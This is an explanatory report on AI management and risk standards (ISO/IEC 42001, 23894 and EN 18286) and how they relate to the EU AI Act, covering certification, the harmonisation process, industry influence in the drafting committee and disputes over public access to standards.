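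23894 recommends much the same process to the firm. It mainly adds advice to talk to the people affected, here applicants from both groups and recruiters. They might object to a 50% limit, or point out that the tool penalises career breaks. But 23894 also leaves the criteria to the firm, and no certification auditor checks whether the firm followed the advice.

Neither standard sets a maximum acceptable difference between the groups. ISO/IEC 42001 does make the difference harder for a firm to ignore, because the firm has to assess impacts, keep records and name someone to accept the risk.

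### Certificates so far

An organisation can follow 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, an outside certification body audits its management system and returns for surveillance audits.

ISO's annual survey of certificates is the usual source for how widely organisations use its management standards. *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the 2024 edition by the certifier Global STD, gives totals for 16 standards, but 42001 is not among them. It lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001.

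Individual announcements identify some certified organisations but don't show how many there are. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained certification covering Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A surveillance audit a year later had no findings. That result applies only to the management of those four services.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. AWS had announced its own two months earlier, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first. The handbook also lists IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. It considers certification credible only from the second half of 2025, once 42006 was in place. On that view, the early certificates deserve a little more caution,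 because the bodies that issued them did not yet have a common standard for auditing AI management systems.

In August 2026, KPMG Canada (2026) announced that it had also been certified. It said that boards and regulators increasingly want to know how organisations govern AI and who is accountable, and that the process had given it experience to share with clients. Consultancies like KPMG have a commercial interest in certification, since they can sell advice on how to get it.

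Even a full count of certificates would not show whether they change what companies do, because companies that seek certification may already have been more careful than their competitors. A useful study would have to compare similar companies with and without a certificate, before and after the audit, and measure outcomes such as incidents, complaints or error rates. An audit without findings is evidence that a company follows its procedures, but it does not measure these outcomes.

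### Auditing procedures or testing products

The main criticism of 42001 is that a certificate confirms an organisation has certain procedures but shows little about how a particular model behaves. Both firms in the example above could be certified, although one tolerates a much larger gap between the groups. A note in the standard's own definitions partly supports this criticism, stating that controls may not always have the intended effect.

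Organizations may also comply only on paper. Matt Davies, SureCloud's chief product officer, says in the company's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that SureCloud regularly sees a strong AI policy alongside a statement of applicability that marks half of Annex A as "not applicable" without evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Davies adds that auditors check the statement first, which suggests a competent audit should catch the worst cases.

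Defenders of process standards can reply that auditors can already check procedures, while many tests of AI products are still immature. SC 42's own plans support this argument. In September 2025, the committee expected its introduction to AI testing standards, and a standard for testing machine learning systems that don't learn continuously, to take up to three years. It expected a specification for systems that keep learning in use to take five years or more. A test also applies to one version of a system under particular conditions. 42001 requires new assessments when significant changes come up, so it can still be useful after a model has been replaced.

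This reply is convincing for general-purpose models, which people use in too many ways for one test to cover. It is less convincing for the job-screening tool, because anyone with the data can calculate selection rates. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation might choose a performance measure and set a minimum value for it. Agreeing on the minimum is harder, because it depends on the job, the country and how people weigh fairness against other aims. A legislature has a better claim to decide that than a committee of standards bodies.

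ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to disclose their limits and results, though a standard could do so without setting the limits itself. An organisation decides whether to share its impact assessment, and has to make its list of necessary controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate". A customer who wants to know how a certified company's AI behaves should therefore ask for the scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability, the risk criteria and the test results for the system in question.

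## How the standards count under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts some of its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants or safety components in certain products. Providers may choose how to meet those duties, but under Article 40 a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. As of early December 2026, EN 18286, a European standard on quality management, has that status under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not, and no other SC 42 standard appears to have it.

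This also matters outside Europe, because the Act covers providers in other countries if someone uses their system's output in the EU (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### From request to presumption

The legal route for a standard to count under the AI Act starts with a formal request from the European Commission to a recognised standards body, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent its first request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 countries. They must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society groups.

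JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the European standards. Its secretariat is Danish Standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). ANSI and China's SAC can vote in SC 42 but not in JTC 21. At the time of the Commission's reply, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, led the working group on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers, who advise on the law but don't vote or draft.

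A European draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. The AI standards were so late that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to publish them without the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this change exceptional and temporary. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the board behind the decision also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of experts who were already active, and put unrelated new projects on hold.

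The Commission then assesses the finished standard, using staff from its AI Office with support from its research service, the Joint Research Centre. They use a checklist to judge whether the text agrees with EU law, whether it is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether others could reproduce its tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, each standard's scope and how the standards fitted together.

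If a standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the reference in the Official Journal. The presumption starts only on publication. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the route to citation. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

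In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the Article 40 presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17, in the next section of the Act. The Commission clearly treats Article 17 as part of the scheme, since it asked for a standard on it, and the 2026 amendment to the Act mentions a presumption for both sections. A provider that follows EN 18286 is probably covered for Article 17, though the wording is less explicit than it is for the other requirements.

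### How an SC 42 text becomes European

The Vienna Agreement links ISO with the European body CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with its European counterpart, CENELEC. Both agreements allow the European side to adopt a finished international standard after its own vote. They also allow joint development, in which one side leads the drafting and both vote on the text in parallel. An adopted text has a name beginning "EN ISO/IEC", and the national members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

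This saves work and keeps European companies on the same standards as their foreign competitors. But it does not create a presumption of conformity, which requires the Commission to have requested the standard and cited it in the Official Journal.

SC 42 says it has set up a group for its work with JTC 21, as it has for its work with two other JTC 1 subcommittees. Such a group can compare work programmes and propose joint projects, but it cannot approve a text for either committee. The closest cooperation is on ISO/IEC TS 22440, JWG 4's specification on AI in safety functions. SC 42, JTC 21 and the IEC committee on functional safety planned joint ballots on it. Even if all three approve it, it cannot become a harmonised standard while it is a technical specification, because only a full European standard can. JWG 4 has said it may consider turning it into an International Standard later.

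### Why a 42001 certificate is not enough

The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable for meeting Article 17, the duty on quality management, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and scope, and leave out a control in Annex A if its risk assessment finds the control unnecessary. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. The system must cover 13 listed items, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring of the product once it is on the market, and reporting of serious incidents. A provider cannot leave out an item because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. A small company may meet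 the requirements more simply than a large one, but the 2026 amendment keeps the same level of protection for both.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as a benefit for AI systems developed in accordance with the standards, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns an organisation's management system. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should apply to a product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an exception because Article 17 regulates how the provider is organised.

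A certified company should already have audits, records and assigned responsibilities, which it can build on for Article 17 and show to a regulator as evidence. But it can't expect the regulator to presume from the certificate that it meets the remaining requirements.

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. The standard applies across sectors to organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a wider set of standards for high-risk AI. The October 2025 draft defined separate groups of terms for management systems and the AI Act, so companies that know 42001 will recognise some of the vocabulary. EN 18286 covers one of the Act's duties, and a provider that follows it still has to show that its system meets the others, so CEN and CENELEC overstate its effect when they say it "changes everything".

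### Risk to the organisation or to people

ISO/IEC 23894 differs in the same way from Article 9, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. The standard ties risk to an organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a missed business opportunity does not count as a risk.

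Both SC 42 standards also cover effects on people, but they let the organisation judge those effects by its own criteria. Article 9 limits that freedom by requiring the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

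In the job-screening example, the second firm could keep its tool under 42001 because it had set its own limit at 50%. Under Article 9, the provider of the tool would have to treat the gap between the groups as a risk to applicants' right to equal treatment and reduce it as far as feasible, whatever limit it had chosen. Article 9 has no 80% rule either, so people could still disagree about how large a gap is acceptable.

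A harmonised standard could narrow that room. JTC 21 has written its own draft on risk management, prEN 18228, instead of relying on ISO/IEC 23894. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Until the Commission cites a final version, no standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 9.

### Where each standard stands

The table shows the position of the main SC 42 texts in December 2026.

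| SC 42 text | Subject | Position in Europe | Cited for the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Adopted unchanged; EN 18286 takes its place for Article 17 | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management guidance | Adopted unchanged; prEN 18228 is to take its place for Article 9 | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | Adopted unchanged | No |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Describing AI systems transparently | Jointly developed | No |
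| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Jointly developed; JTC 21 also has its own draft, prEN 18229-1 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | AI in safety functions | Jointly developed, with joint ballots planned | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Managing data quality | Chinese claim of use by EU bodies, which it does not name | No |

The last row comes from a press conference in Beijing on 24 November 2026. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard developed under Chinese leadership, as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026), which reports his statement, does not name the bodies.

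The claim could be true in a weak sense, since JTC 21's experts may well have consulted 5259-4 when working on data requirements, and a company can use it to organise its own checks. But JTC 21 belongs to two private organisations, not to the EU, and a document doesn't gain legal force by being used as a reference. On the evidence so far, 5259-4 has not become a European compliance standard.

### When the duties apply

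The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates that July, partly because the standards were late. Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, they now apply:

- from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
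- from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own harmonised standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards where these cover the same requirements.

The amendment also explains that, under a grace period, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for some time without a quality management system under Article 17.

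The remaining standards may arrive only just in time. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the expected publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and its *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the logging standard. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the logging standard would be cited around the end of August 2027, three months before the first duties begin. If it were delayed by more than those three months, providers would have to show compliance without it.

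The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Industry's weight in JTC 21

Harmonised standards have legal effects, so who writes them is a more sensitive question in JTC 21 than in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and other large companies were pushing for light standards that could hollow out the Act. It said that independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and short of money. Its evidence came from social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in the work.

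The Commission disputes the numbers, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. It also says that industry has a legitimate role because drafting needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. On the shortage of money, it cites its annual funding for groups representing consumers (€1.37 million), the environment (€833,000), workers (€366,000) and small firms (€1.65 million). Those sums cover all standardisation, not only AI.

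The questionnaire is inconclusive. The Commission has no official figures on who the experts work for, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. An "independent" expert might also be a consultant with corporate clients. A group that makes up most of the experts may still not work most of the hours, and a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The small drafting groups of October 2025 may have made this worse, since they favour people who were already active. But interviews with about ten participants are too few to show that companies got their way on particular clauses. Comparing successive drafts with the comments of named participants would give better evidence, but outsiders cannot do this.

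Secrecy has therefore become the main issue. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle and points to the code of conduct that every participant must respect. But the code restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part and whom they work for. CEO complained to the Ombudsman, asking for public minutes and for experts' affiliations and clients. The Commission replied that it did not hold documents showing affiliations, and that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

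The European Ombudsman replied that important issues remained, including access to agendas and minutes and the make-up of JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing affiliations seems a modest step that would let outsiders check both sides' figures without revealing the text of a draft.

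### Free access to standards

The second dispute arises because standards bodies fund part of their work by selling standards, but people should be able to read the law for free. *Is it really all about the money?* recounts how two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards connected with toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing CEN's copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

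Both sides claimed some success. CEN-CENELEC (2024) stressed that the judgment did not deny copyright protection, although the Court's adviser had proposed to do so. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation, according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (2024), because national bodies could no longer sell standards that the Commission had to provide for free. Copyright still limits how readers may reuse the documents, but it does little to protect the income of bodies that rely on selling copies.

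ISO and IEC have asked the EU General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 that extended access to their own standards (*Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). They argue that the earlier judgment concerned only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest in international standards was as strong. They also say that the Commission took their property without fair compensation, ignored the EU's trade obligations, failed to consult them and made the documents available to anyone in the world. No ruling in the case, T-631/24, appears to have been published by early December 2026.

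The Court gave a related judgment on 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24. According to IBF Solutions, the case arose from a Dutch dispute over cigarette emissions, in which an EU directive relied on measurement methods from ISO standards. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) said that the Court had repeated that the public needs access to standards with legal effects, and had again left copyright unchanged. The case shows that questions of access can also arise for ISO standards, but the directive named those standards, whereas the AI Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001.

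In the Commission's own view, AI standards must be publicly accessible only once they are cited. That has applied to EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but it does not apply to 42001 or the uncited drafts. ISO and IEC therefore have a reason to be wary of their texts becoming harmonised standards, since they would gain influence but could lose sales. IBF Solutions warned that free access could, for this reason, cause European standards to diverge from international ones. JTC 21 had other grounds for writing its own texts on quality and risk, but if ISO and IEC lose their case, the next SC 42 standard that does suit the Act may be harder to bring into European law.
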